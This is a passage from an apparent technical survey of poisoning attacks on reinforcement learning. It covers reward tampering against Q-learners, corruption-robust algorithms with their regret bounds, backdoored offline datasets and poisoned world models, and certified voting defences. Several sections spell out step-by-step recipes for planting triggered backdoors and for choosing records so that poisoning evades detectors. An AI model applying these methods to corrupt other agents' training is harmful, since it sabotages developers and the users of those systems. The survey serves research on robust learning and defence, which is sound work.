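The guarantee for the Fast Adaptive Attack requires that the attack never needs to change a reward by more than the size limit. A learner that updates slowly is much harder to steer in this way, because it multiplies each reward by a low learning rate. To move a Q-value by 0.4 in one step, the attacker has to change the reward by 0.44 if the learning rate is 0.9, as it was in all of these experiments, but by 40 if it is 0.01.

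Zhang and colleagues' bound on the expected number of steps before the target policy takes hold is

kSAH/(1 − ε) + A/(1 − ε) × (A/ε)^k × D

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the maximum length of an episode. The learner explores with probability ε, and k is the number of states where the attacker wants a particular action. D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, when the learner takes the best route but keeps exploring. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor (A/ε)^k is 20 when k = 1 and 8,000 when k = 3. The bound is polynomial in S only if H and D are polynomial in S and k grows no faster than the logarithm of S. In grid worlds, where the agent moves between neighbouring squares, D grows at most quadratically with the number of squares.

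Travel time can grow exponentially with the number of moves required. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studied how fast the best possible teacher could impose a policy if it could set rewards of any size. The hardest case in the paper is a corridor in which any wrong move wastes the rest of the episode. Suppose the corridor takes ten moves, the learner makes a wrong move 10% of the time and the right move succeeds half the time. The learner gets through with probability (0.9 × 0.5)^10, or about once in 2,900 episodes. No choice of rewards can improve these odds, because rewards do not change where a move leads.

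An attacker who can also choose which possible next state occurs only has to wait for ten correct moves in a row, which takes about three episodes. An attacker who could put the learner in any state and choose its action would need just one step per state. Control over transitions can therefore make an attack take less time as well as less effort.

### The attacker's own decision problem

The Fast Adaptive Attack was designed by hand and is not necessarily the best attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing the reward changes is itself an MDP, so the attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn how to attack. The state consists of the environment's latest step and the learner's whole Q-table, the action is the change to the reward, and the cost measures how far the Q-table is from one that produces the target policy.

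They tried this with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. TD3 alone never taught the victim all the target actions in four tests, probably because it rarely found the states that mattered. Starting TD3 from the Fast Adaptive Attack and training it to adjust that attack reduced the time needed from about 30 steps to 13 on the five-state chain, and from about 1,000 steps to 500 on a 10 × 10 grid with one of two target policies.

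McMahan and colleagues later extended this view to tampering with states, observations, actions and rewards when the victim's policy is fixed. In each round, the attacker makes one decision for each kind of tampering and then receives its own reward. That reward can be the victim's loss, or 1 whenever the victim takes the target action. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the attacker's MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so standard planning finds an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker who does not know the environment can learn the attack instead.

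In one test, the victim crossed a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some squares, and the attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored regions. Without an attack, the victim scored 3. The best attack on its observations reduced this to −100, and the best attack on its actions reduced it to −160. A victim that planned for the worst attack took a path between the two regions and still scored 3. Planning such a defence is NP-hard in general if the attacker can forge observations, but takes polynomial time if the victim always sees the true state and the task has a fixed length.

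These guarantees do not carry over easily to training. McMahan and colleagues' method also works for a victim whose actions depend on a limited stretch of its past, but the attacker's MDP then grows with the number of possible pasts. A learner that picks between two headlines and sees a click or no click has 4^20 possible histories after 20 rounds, about a trillion. Zhang and colleagues avoided listing these histories by summarising the past in the Q-table. But the table's entries can take any value, so Zhang and colleagues had to use deep reinforcement learning, which does not guarantee an optimal attack.

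## 2019 to 2026: reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate corruption

A bandit learner can protect itself by widening its error margins and dropping an arm only when the evidence against it is strong. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) proved in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* that the simplest way of extending this method to the actions in every state of an MDP fails even when nobody attacks.

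### Why elimination is not enough

Their proof uses an MDP that works like a combination lock. Each episode lasts H steps. In each of H states, one of A actions moves the learner forward, and the others send it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1, for taking the right action in the last state.

An elimination algorithm picks at random among the actions it has not ruled out. Until it has opened the lock once, it can't rule out any action, because a lock that never gives a reward would look the same, and all actions would be equally good in it. With A actions and H steps, it therefore opens the lock with probability 1/A^H per episode, or about once in a million episodes for two actions and 20 steps. The theorem gives a regret of at least n/8 over n episodes, for any n up to A^H/4, so the regret in this example exceeds 32,000 over the first 262,000 episodes.

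UCBVI, a version of UCB for MDPs, opens the lock much sooner. It estimates the rewards and transitions, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and computes Q-values backwards from the last step. A bonus in a distant state raises the value of the actions that lead there, so the learner explores that state. But like UCB, UCBVI can stop trying a good action after a few false records early on.

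A mistake also does more harm in an MDP. A learner that wrongly drops an action can no longer reach the states that only this action leads to. A false transition credits an action with all the future reward from the wrong state, whereas a false reward changes the value of only one step. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) bounds the error in a policy's estimated value, with a unit of transition corruption counting H times as much as a unit of reward corruption.

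Exp3 can handle arbitrary rewards, but no comparable algorithm exists for arbitrary transitions. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), when transitions are arbitrary and the learner competes with policies that can use the whole history, the best achievable regret over T episodes is of order √((SA)^H × T) for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this exceeds T until T reaches ten billion, so useful guarantees need some limit on the corruption.

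### Slow layers that supervise fast ones

Lykouris and colleagues combined optimism with elimination. Their learner runs in layers, like the bandit algorithm from 2018, and layer ℓ keeps the data from about one episode in 2^ℓ. Each layer computes an upper and a lower estimate of every Q-value. If an action's upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate, the layer removes that action from the faster layers' options for the current episode. Each layer chooses the remaining action with the highest upper estimate instead of picking at random.

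A fast layer may reach states that the slow layers never visit, where they have no data to correct it. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a slower layer mid-episode, and that layer usually keeps control until the end. Another difficulty is that an optimistic learner stops choosing a bad action without ever proving that it is bad. So each layer ℓ also computes estimates from all episodes, with margins wide enough for about 2^ℓ corrupted ones, and uses whichever estimate is tighter.

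In this work C is the number of corrupted episodes, however much the attacker changes in each. Without factors of H and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

(1 + C) × [√(SAT) + SA(C + S)]

If good and bad actions have clearly different Q-values, a quantity that grows only like log T can replace √(SAT).

UCBVI with bonuses widened for up to C̄ corrupted episodes is much simpler and does as well or better in hard problems. Its regret is of order √(SAT) + SA × C̄ + S²A if C is at most C̄. With 10 states, 10 actions, a million episodes and C̄ = 100, this is about 21,000. The layered bound exceeds two million for C = 100, which is too large to guarantee anything. Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge this, but their algorithm is better when corruption is rare and the gaps between actions are large, because its regret can then stay logarithmic.

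### Where the square of the corruption comes from

Chen and colleagues measure corruption by the size of the changes rather than the number of corrupted episodes. At each step, they take the largest change across all state-action pairs, then sum these separately for rewards (C_R) and transition probabilities (C_P). Their algorithm treats every policy as a bandit arm and applies BARBAR, so it never permanently eliminates a policy.

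A problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps has 2^100 policies, so the learner can't try them one by one. It keeps a pool of recorded steps for each state and action, and combines these records to simulate episodes of policies it hasn't run. It runs a policy in the environment only when the pools are too small to simulate it. The number of episodes it needs therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, but its computing time grows with the number itself, which makes the algorithm impractical.

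Against a weak adversary, the regret is of order √T + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R). If the attacker changes only rewards, C_P is zero and the corruption adds only C_R. Corrupting transitions adds a C_P² term, because an attacker can first corrupt the transitions in one epoch without the learner noticing, then disrupt the next epoch so badly that the pools do not fill. The learner discards and repeats that epoch while still relying on the false estimates from the one before, and the attacker can do this repeatedly.

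Chen and colleagues also considered a stronger adversary, who sees the learner's policy, or even each action, before choosing the corruption. Choosing policies at random no longer helps, so their second algorithm permanently eliminates policies, but only when they appear worse by a very wide margin. Its regret bound is of order √T + (C_P + C_R)², which guarantees nothing once the total corruption reaches about √T.

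### Running several guesses at once

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei, Dann and Zimmert, reduced the corruption term to C itself with an algorithm that doesn't know C and runs efficiently. It builds on a base algorithm that needs a guess, such as UCBVI with widened bonuses, and works as follows:

1. The learner sets up copies of the base algorithm with guesses of about √T, 2√T, 4√T and so on. Lower guesses would gain nothing, because the regret bound contains √T anyway.
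2. Before each episode, it draws one copy at random. The lowest guess has a probability of just over a half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth. Only the chosen copy acts and learns.
3. After the episode, the learner divides each copy's total reward by the probability of drawing that copy. This estimates what the copy would have earned by acting every time.
4. If a copy trails one with a higher guess by more than its own regret bound and chance can explain, the lowest guess must be too low. The learner discards it and returns to step 2 with fresh copies of the rest.

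Suppose T is a million and C is 4,000, so the guesses are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and upwards. The copy with the guess of 4,000 acts in an eighth of the episodes, so against a weak adversary it encounters only about 500 of the corruption and needs bonuses wide enough for that amount. The first copy also allows for about 500 but encounters about 2,000. The comparison in step 4 detects the problem if this ruins the copy's performance, and keeping the copy does no harm if it still performs well.

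The learner compares only the copies' total rewards, so it doesn't matter that they visit different states, whereas the layers had to judge each other's actions state by state. The regret is of order √T + C, or about 11,000 for a million episodes and C = 10,000. The bounds with C² are useless at these values.

As with BARBAR, C counts the largest planned change in each episode, so attacks that change little in total, such as those of Rakhsha and colleagues, do not contradict this bound.

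Comparing the copies adds about √T to the regret, even in easy problems. A refined version can avoid this if one policy beats all others by at least Δ. It runs the copies for a trial period and notes which policy was used most by the copy with the lowest guess of the corruption. It then plays that policy in most episodes, and in the rest it runs a second robust learner that can't use that policy. Confirming a lead of Δ takes about 1/Δ² of the second learner's episodes, and each adds about Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. If the lead doesn't hold, the algorithm doubles its lowest guess and starts a longer trial. When the guess reaches √T, it switches to the simpler method. The regret is of order min(1/Δ, √T) + C. With Δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, the first term is 100 instead of 1,000.

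### Problems too large for a table

With millions of states, a learner can't keep separate estimates for each one and has to generalise from features or with a more flexible class of functions. Wei and colleagues also applied their method to linear MDPs, but there the efficient version has regret of order √((1 + C)T), about 100,000 in the example with C = 10,000. They reached √T + C only with a computationally inefficient algorithm. For a broad class of nonlinear functions, they obtained √((1 + C)T), again with an inefficient algorithm.

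According to *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024), Ye and co-authors extended He and colleagues' weighting of records to general function classes in 2023, with a corruption term that matches the lower bound. Without features to measure its uncertainty about a record, the learner looks at how much two functions can disagree about that record when they nearly agree on all earlier ones. If they can disagree a lot, the record gets a low weight.

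That method estimates values directly, whereas Ye and colleagues' learner chooses among models of the transitions, with the rewards already known. It keeps the models under which the recorded transitions are likely, again giving uncertain records less weight, and plans with the most optimistic of them. The adversary is strong because it sees the state and action before altering the probabilities of the next state. The regret is of order √T + C. In a linear MDP with d features, the corruption term is HdC, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this order.

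Their C measures *relative* changes in probability. Raising the chance of a transition from 1% to 2% adds 1 to C, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02. The adversary also can't cause a transition that is impossible in the true MDP. This excludes the pop-up on the news site, where stories never bore curious readers unless someone interferes.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) allows corruption only in the rewards, which it writes as losses. The learner doesn't know the transitions, which stay fixed. When the losses follow a fixed distribution apart from the corruption, regret is of order U + √(UC), where U grows like log² T / Δ and Δ is now the smallest gap between Q-values. As with Tsallis-INF, regret is measured on the corrupted losses.

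The same algorithm also has a guarantee for losses that follow no pattern, which depends on how hard the sequence of losses is. If the best policy loses only 100 in total over a million episodes, the regret bound is of the order of √100 = 10 rather than √1,000,000 = 1,000, apart from factors for the size of the MDP. Steady losses also lower the bound, though having to learn the transitions always adds something to it.

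The table leaves out logarithms and the size of the MDP.

| Algorithm | Problem | Adversary | Needs C? | Efficient? | Regret at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised layers, Lykouris and colleagues | Finite MDP | Weak | No | Yes | (1 + C)√T + C² |
| Policies as arms, Chen and colleagues | Finite MDP | Weak | No | No | √T + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R) |
| Wide elimination, Chen and colleagues | Finite MDP | Strong | No | No | √T + (C_P + C_R)² |
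| Several guesses, Wei and colleagues | Finite MDP | Weak | No | Yes | min(1/Δ, √T) + C |
| Several guesses, Wei and colleagues | Linear MDP | Weak | No | Yes | √((1 + C)T) |
| Several guesses, Wei and colleagues | Linear MDP | Weak | No | No | √T + C |
| Weighted models, Ye and colleagues | General class of models | Strong | Needs an allowance | No general method known | √T + C |
| Policy optimisation, Li and colleagues | Finite MDP, false rewards only | Weak | No | Yes | U + √(UC), on corrupted losses |

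### When a fixed share of the episodes is false

If an attacker controls 1% of a site's visitors, the amount of corruption C grows in proportion to the number of episodes T. A bound of √T + C then limits the average loss per episode to the order of 1%, but the efficient algorithm that achieves this bound works only against a weak adversary. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers a strong adversary, which sees each action and its true outcome and can then replace the reward and next state with any values, in up to a share ε of the episodes. The learner doesn't know ε.

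More data cannot make up for this. Zhang and colleagues construct two MDPs that share no good policy and that the adversary can make look alike. So for every learner, there is an MDP on which, with probability at least 1/4, the final policy is worse than the best by ε / (2(1 − γ)). If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, this gap is 0.05 for ε = 1% and γ = 0.9.

Natural policy gradient, an existing algorithm, comes fairly close to this limit. It shifts the policy in small steps towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. If the false rewards stay within a fixed range, it finds a policy within order √ε of the best. To handle false rewards of any size, Zhang and colleagues filter out suspicious data with tools from robust statistics, but the guarantee weakens to order ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, these bounds are 0.1 and about 0.32 before constants, so the filtered version's guarantee is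 weak unless corruption is very rare. Both results assume that Q-values are linear in known features. A version with neural networks, which the theory doesn't cover, performed well despite corruption on simulated robot tasks.

Bogunovic and colleagues proved that a strong adversary with a small unknown budget can take control of any learner with low regret. Their result does not apply to this guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the final policy and not the reward lost during training. The learner can keep trying actions that look bad, so an attacker who wants to hide a good action has to corrupt many episodes.

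### Working backwards from a minimal attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, set no limit on the size of the attack. Their agent plans from a complete table of rewards that someone may have poisoned. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by some margin. Such an attacker stops as soon as it reaches the margin, so a lead of exactly that size over the next-best policy is evidence of an attack.

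Suppose a single-click site has true click rates of 0.4 for a story and 0.5 for gossip, and the attacker wants the story to lead by 0.1. The smallest change raises the story to 0.5 and lowers gossip to 0.4. The agent then observes a lead of exactly 0.1. If it is also given the attacker's margin, it can infer that the true rates are 0.5 − x for the story and 0.4 + x for gossip, for some x of zero or more.

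The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If it showed the story more than half the time, a large x could make its result arbitrarily bad. Showing more gossip would also lower the worst case. The agent therefore shows each headline half the time, so x cancels out and it earns 0.45. Its loss against the best headline is 0.05, compared with 0.1 if it had trusted the table.

In an MDP, the agent finds every neighbour of the target policy whose score is lower by exactly the margin. For each one, the attacker may have lowered rewards that the neighbour collects more often than the target and raised those it collects less often, by an unknown amount. The agent considers only policies whose scores can't fall when such changes are undone, and picks the one with the highest score in the poisoned table. That policy's true score is therefore at least its poisoned score. The agent can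 find it quickly by solving a linear program.

Despite that guarantee, Banihashem and colleagues show that in some MDPs the defence can do worse than the attacker's target policy by any amount. In simulations on two small navigation tasks, though, it scored clearly better than the target policy as long as the agent didn't underestimate the margin.

An agent that doesn't know the margin has to assume an upper limit for it. If the attacker uses a larger margin, the defence fails completely. Suppose the agent on the single-click site assumes a margin of at most 0.1 and the attacker aims for 0.11. The agent concludes that nobody has changed the table and always shows the story. Setting the limit high can reduce clicks even when there is no attack. If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.4, the agent can't tell this table from the poisoned one, so it shows gossip half the time and loses 0.05 clicks per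 visitor.

The guarantee also fails if the attacker doesn't make the smallest change. Suppose the attacker leaves gossip's click rate at 0.5 and raises the story's from 0.4 to 0.6. The story again leads by 0.1, so the agent splits visitors evenly between the two and calculates that it will get at least 0.55 clicks per visitor. It gets 0.45, because the true rates are not among those it allowed for.

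Small random changes can also hide the trace. When Banihashem and colleagues added noise to the table after the attack, the agent missed some of the neighbours that had trailed by exactly the margin, and its score fell. Accepting approximate matches helped, but made the agent do worse on tables without noise. An attacker could presumably add such noise deliberately, though this would make the total change slightly larger.

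## 2019 to 2026: poisoned datasets in offline reinforcement learning

Unlike an attacker who tampers with live training, someone who edits a recorded dataset can study every record before deciding what to change. They may not have to break into any system, because developers often train offline agents on datasets that other people have published.

### The smallest edit that works

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, calculated the smallest change to logged rewards that makes a learner adopt a target policy. Their learner builds a model of the environment from the log, estimating transition probabilities by counting and the reward for each state and action by averaging. It then computes the best policy for that model. The attacker has the log and knows this procedure, so it can predict which policy the learner would compute from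 any edited log.

The attacker replaces the original rewards r⁰ with new rewards r, and makes ‖r − r⁰‖ as small as possible under three conditions:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The learner averages the edited rewards | R̂(s, a) = average of r over all records of action a in state s |
| Q-values follow from the learner's model and the target policy | Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ × (expected Q-value of the target action in the next state) |
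| The target action wins everywhere by a margin ε | Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a |

The size ‖r − r⁰‖ can be the total change, the square root of the summed squares or the largest single change. The three conditions on the attack are all linear, so standard software finds the best attack. An attack that meets them always exists, because the attacker could overwrite the logged rewards so that the target action always earns (1 − γ)ε and every other action earns −γε. Each target action then has a Q-value of ε, and every other action has a Q-value of 0. This usually changes the rewards far more than necessary, but it shows that the attacker never has to change the recorded states or actions.

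As with edited bandit logs, the total change needed depends on the number of records in the log. To cut the click rate for stories shown to curious readers from 0.4 to below 0.14, the attacker must delete 261 clicks if the log has 1,000 such records, but only three if it has ten.

Ma and colleagues also proved limits on the attack's size. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the target action trails another action in any state, including the margin. The largest single change must be between (1 − γ)/2 × Δ and (1 + γ)/2 × Δ, the same two factors as in the limits for Q-learning. The upper limit on the total change grows with the number of records, while the lower limit grows with the number of records for the least recorded action.

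In one test, a learner used 400 records to learn to control a simulated vehicle. It drove to the origin when trained on the clean records, but to a point one unit away after the attack changed the rewards. The square root of the summed squares was 0.73 for the changes and 112.94 for the original rewards, so a typical record with a reward of around 5.6 changed by about 0.04.

### Backdoors in published data

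This calculation requires the attacker to write the learner's response as an equation, which isn't possible with a deep network. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that works without knowledge of the learning algorithm. The attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset, and any agent trained on it has a backdoor.

The hard part is finding a bad action to teach. If the attacker adds a trigger to some records and lowers their rewards, the agent learns to avoid the recorded action but not which harmful action to take instead. The dataset may not contain many harmful actions either, because a reasonably good policy usually collected it. Gong and colleagues' attack therefore works as follows:

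1. The attacker trains a second agent on the clean dataset with the objective reversed, so that it learns to earn as little as possible.
2. The attacker picks 10% of the records at random and looks up what this weak agent would do in each state.
3. In each of these records, the attacker replaces the action with the weak agent's choice, adds the trigger to the state, and raises the reward to a value above three quarters of those in the dataset.

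Reversing the objective would work badly in online training, because a robot rewarded for failing would fall over at once and never learn how to fail later in an episode. An offline dataset avoids this problem because it already covers many different states.

Gong and colleagues tested nine offline algorithms on three simulated robots and a driving task. For the robots, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values. For the car, it was a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. Without the trigger, the agents' performance fell by an average of 3.4%. With it, performance fell much further, especially when the trigger stayed on for 20 steps in a row:

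| Task | Average loss, trigger on for 20 steps in a row | Average loss, about 20 separate triggered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Lane driving | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that no algorithm they tested was immune. This is true of the averages, but the damage varied a lot, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) lost only 9.1% on the driving task. One algorithm lost almost nothing on Hopper, but it had barely learned the task in the first place.

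Retraining on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Gong and colleagues trained the poisoned agents further on the clean records that the attack had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training, and the agents' average performance under the trigger improved by at most 8.1% in any task. Clean records presumably contain no examples of the trigger, so training on them does not correct the network's response to it.

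Detection had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained network, identified only 2 of the 36 poisoned agents. Activation clustering, which looks for inputs that form a separate group in the network's internal activity, mostly failed on the robots. But on the driving task it picked out every triggered image without a false alarm for one algorithm, and did nearly as well for two others, probably because the trigger there was a white patch, which stands out more than the ordinary velocity reading used as the trigger on the robots.

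### Spending the budget on influential records

Picking records at random wastes much of the attacker's budget. Some records influence training more than others, and a common measure of this is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) − Q(s, a)

It measures how far a record disagrees with the current Q-values. A record with a large error pulls harder on the network during training.

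Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used TD errors to divide one budget among all the records. Their attack has no trigger and aims to make the agent perform badly. If δᵢ is the TD error of record i and εᵢ is the size of the change to that record, the attacker maximises the sum of |δᵢ| × εᵢ while keeping the sum of εᵢ² within the budget. The solution makes each εᵢ proportional to |δᵢ|.

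Suppose two records have TD errors of 7 and 1, and the squares of the changes to them can sum to at most 2. Changing both records by 1 gives an effect of 7 + 1 = 8. Changing them by 1.4 and 0.2 uses the same budget and gives 9.8 + 0.2 = 10. The formula uses only TD error to estimate a record's influence, which also depends on how the network's output responds to changes in its parameters.

Qiu and colleagues report results for the two-legged walker. The table shows final scores in the setting where their attack did the most damage.

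| Learner | Clean data | Random changes | Equal-sized changes to high-error records | Changes proportional to TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 3,718 | 3,152 | 929 | 681 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 2,984 | 2,751 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Which records the attacker changes affects the damage more than how the attacker divides the budget among them. When the attacker made well-aimed changes to randomly chosen records, CQL still scored 2,129. In one of CQL's seven settings, equal-sized changes did slightly more damage than proportional ones. Qiu and colleagues describe their attack as hard to detect but report no detection test.

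### Poison that resembles the data

The algorithms in that table were all designed to avoid overestimating the value of actions that are rare in the dataset. An ordinary Q-learner tends to make this error because it can't try those actions and correct its estimates. CQL lowers the Q-values of actions that are unusual in the data, BCQ only considers actions similar to the recorded ones, and IQL avoids evaluating actions outside the data.

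This caution also weakens crude poisoning attacks. If an attacker gives a high reward to an extreme movement that appears nowhere else in the dataset, CQL may push its Q-value back down. But CQL checks only whether an action is unusual, not whether its reward is true. An attacker can therefore choose a harmful action close to the recorded ones, and CQL will treat the false reward as it would any other.

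Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, built a backdoor on this principle. They changed only 5% of the records, half as many as Gong and colleagues, and chose those with the largest TD errors. To find a harmful action, they started from the recorded one and adjusted it in a few small steps to lower its estimated Q-value. The trigger sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile. They chose a reading that normally rises and falls with others and left the others unchanged, so each reading looks normal on its own and only the combination is unusual.

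When the trigger appeared every 10 steps on the two-legged walker, CQL's score fell from 3,430 to 452, compared with 1,336 under Gong and colleagues' attack, which altered twice as many records. IQL's score fell from 1,429 to 141 and BCQ's from 2,035 to 372. But when the trigger appeared only every 20 steps, CQL still scored 3,166, so the robot could apparently recover from a single bad movement if it had enough time before the next.

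The choice of records mattered most in these tests. When the attack changed a random 5% of records instead, CQL scored 2,972 on the walker rather than 452. The evidence for choosing actions close to the data is weaker, because cruder actions sometimes work against a conservative learner too. Replacing the close actions with those of a reversed agent, as in the earlier attack, raised CQL's score on the walker from 452 to 994 but lowered it on the running robot from 2,873 to 2,281.

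Using more poison can make the attack easier to detect. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the budget to 10%, CQL's score without any trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382 on the walker and from 1,941 to 937 on the one-legged robot, which a developer testing the agent would probably notice. The older trigger, made of median readings, caused a similar drop on the one-legged robot even with a 5% budget. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to median readings being so common that the agent treats normal states as triggered ones.

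### Poisoned world models

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state, and plan by simulating different sequences of actions in it. Developers may train such a model on a large dataset and later update it with records from a particular robot. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked this update. Their attacker can change the recorded next state in up to 10% of the new records but does not change the rewards or actions.

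The attack has two stages. The attacker first looks for a harmful world model that is still close to the truth. It does this by minimising

(the agent's true return when it plans with the model) + λ × (the model's prediction error)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying close. In the second stage, the attacker has to get the victim to learn this model from data. It selects the records that disagree most with the harmful model, then adjusts their next states until ordinary training on the edited data would push the victim's network in the direction of that model. A penalty keeps each false state about as far from the true one as the clean model's own errors.

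Hu and colleagues mainly attacked an agent that had learned from a million clean records and then received 5,000 new ones. When 10% of the new records were poisoned, the agent's score on a task with a running robot dog fell from 637 to 478. A random version of the attack, without the carefully chosen harmful model, reduced it only to 607. On a task with a running cheetah, the full attack lowered the score only from 838 to 806, and on a pushing task it did less damage than the random version.

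These numbers come from settings that favour stealth. On the pushing task, Hu and colleagues ran a detector that adds up prediction errors along each trajectory. It distinguished aggressively poisoned trajectories from clean ones fairly well, scoring 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.509 against the stealthy version. Another common defence, leaving out the records that deviate most from the model's predictions, made the damage worse on a walking task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned records caused the defence to discard clean ones.

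In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's network and edits the network's internal encodings of states. Someone tampering with a real robot's log would have to find camera images or sensor readings that produce the edited encodings. Hu and colleagues have only preliminary results for this harder case.

### What no offline learner can avoid

Some damage is unavoidable, even though a better algorithm might resist any of these attacks. Suppose a news site's log covers ten headlines equally and an attacker can alter 1% of the records. By altering only records for one headline, the attacker can change 10% of them and shift that headline's observed click rate by up to 0.1. Two sites whose true click rates for that headline differ by 0.1 can then have the same log. As in online learning, more data does not help if the corrupted share stays the same.

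With d headlines and a corrupted share ε, the same reasoning gives a possible shift of dε. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order for offline learning in linear MDPs with d features. The bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards.

Uneven coverage makes poisoning more damaging. If a headline makes up a share p of the log, the attacker can move its click rate by up to ε/p. When ε = 1%, that is 0.02 for a headline with p = 50%, but every record of a headline with p = 1% might be false. A learner that knows ε can subtract this possible shift from each headline's average and pick the headline with the highest result. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on coverage itself.

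The problem is harder for a learner that doesn't know ε. Suppose 99% of the log shows gossip with a click rate of 0.5, and 1% shows a story with a click rate of 0.9. If the log is clean, the learner should choose the story. If an attacker controls 1% of the records, the story's true rate could be zero, and the learner should choose gossip. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that does well in one does badly in the other. Online, against a weak adversary, a learner can get around this by trying several guesses of the corruption level and comparing the rewards they earn, but an offline learner can't collect new rewards to compare.

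Ye and co-authors' weighting of uncertain records for general function classes also works on a fixed dataset if the total corruption C is known. In a linear MDP with n records, the corruption then adds an error of order dC/n. If an attacker fully corrupts a share ε of the records, C is εn, so the added error is of order dε, which matches the lower bound.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

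A bound "of order dε" omits constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much tampering a particular agent can withstand. A *certificate* gives that amount as a number. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) produced the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning under general poisoning, using a method that also works for image classifiers.

The method splits the dataset into, say, 50 parts, using a fixed formula that assigns each trajectory (the record of one whole episode) to a part based only on the trajectory's content. It then trains a separate policy on each part, and the policies vote on the agent's actions.

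Adding or deleting a trajectory affects only one part of the dataset, so it can change only one vote, whatever the false data contains. If 34 policies vote for a car to brake at a crossing and 16 vote to accelerate, an attacker who switches eight votes still leaves braking ahead by 26 to 24. Switching a ninth produces a tie. If ties go to accelerating, the decision is therefore certified against eight additions or deletions. In general, the certified number is half the winner's lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one may have been in one part and the new one may land in another, so a certificate of eight changes covers only four replacements.

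Voting is most vulnerable when the vote is close. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split three to three on the current state, and the first action wins only by the rule for ties, so changing one policy would reverse the decision. Over the last seven states combined, the vote is 36 to 6. An attacker who controls two of the policies can move at most 14 votes, which leaves 22 to 20, so counting recent votes raises the certificate from zero to two. A third method lets the agent choose how many past states to count, but the attacker can influence that choice too, and its certificate in the example is one.

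The table shows how many changes the simple vote on the current state tolerated, averaged over all the decisions in a game. The ranges cover three learning algorithms, and the last two columns give scores for the standard one, DQN.

| Task | Changes tolerated, 30 policies | Changes tolerated, 50 policies | Score, ordinary training | Score, vote of 50 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 9.6–9.9 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
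| Breakout (hitting bricks with a ball) | 1.1–1.4 | 2.1–2.4 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway (driving in traffic) | 4.2–5.0 | 6.5–8.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The differences between tasks reflect how often the policies agree. They usually agree in Freeway, where the right move is nearly always forward, but in Breakout the paddle keeps changing direction and they often disagree about when it should. Counting votes from earlier states slightly raised the tolerance in Freeway, but it made the driving agent so slow to change actions that its score fell from 29.1 to 13.4 when votes from four states were counted.

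Fifty policies can never certify more than 25 changes, even when they all agree. The Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories, so the certificate covers at most about 0.02% of them. Training more policies raises this limit but leaves less data for each one.

A certificate for single decisions doesn't directly show how much damage poisoning can do over a whole game, since one changed action can lead to states the clean agent would never have visited. Wu and colleagues therefore also search through every course the game could take if the attacker made a given number of changes, and report the lowest score they find. The search works only if the environment is deterministic and has a limited set of actions.

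### Adding noise during training

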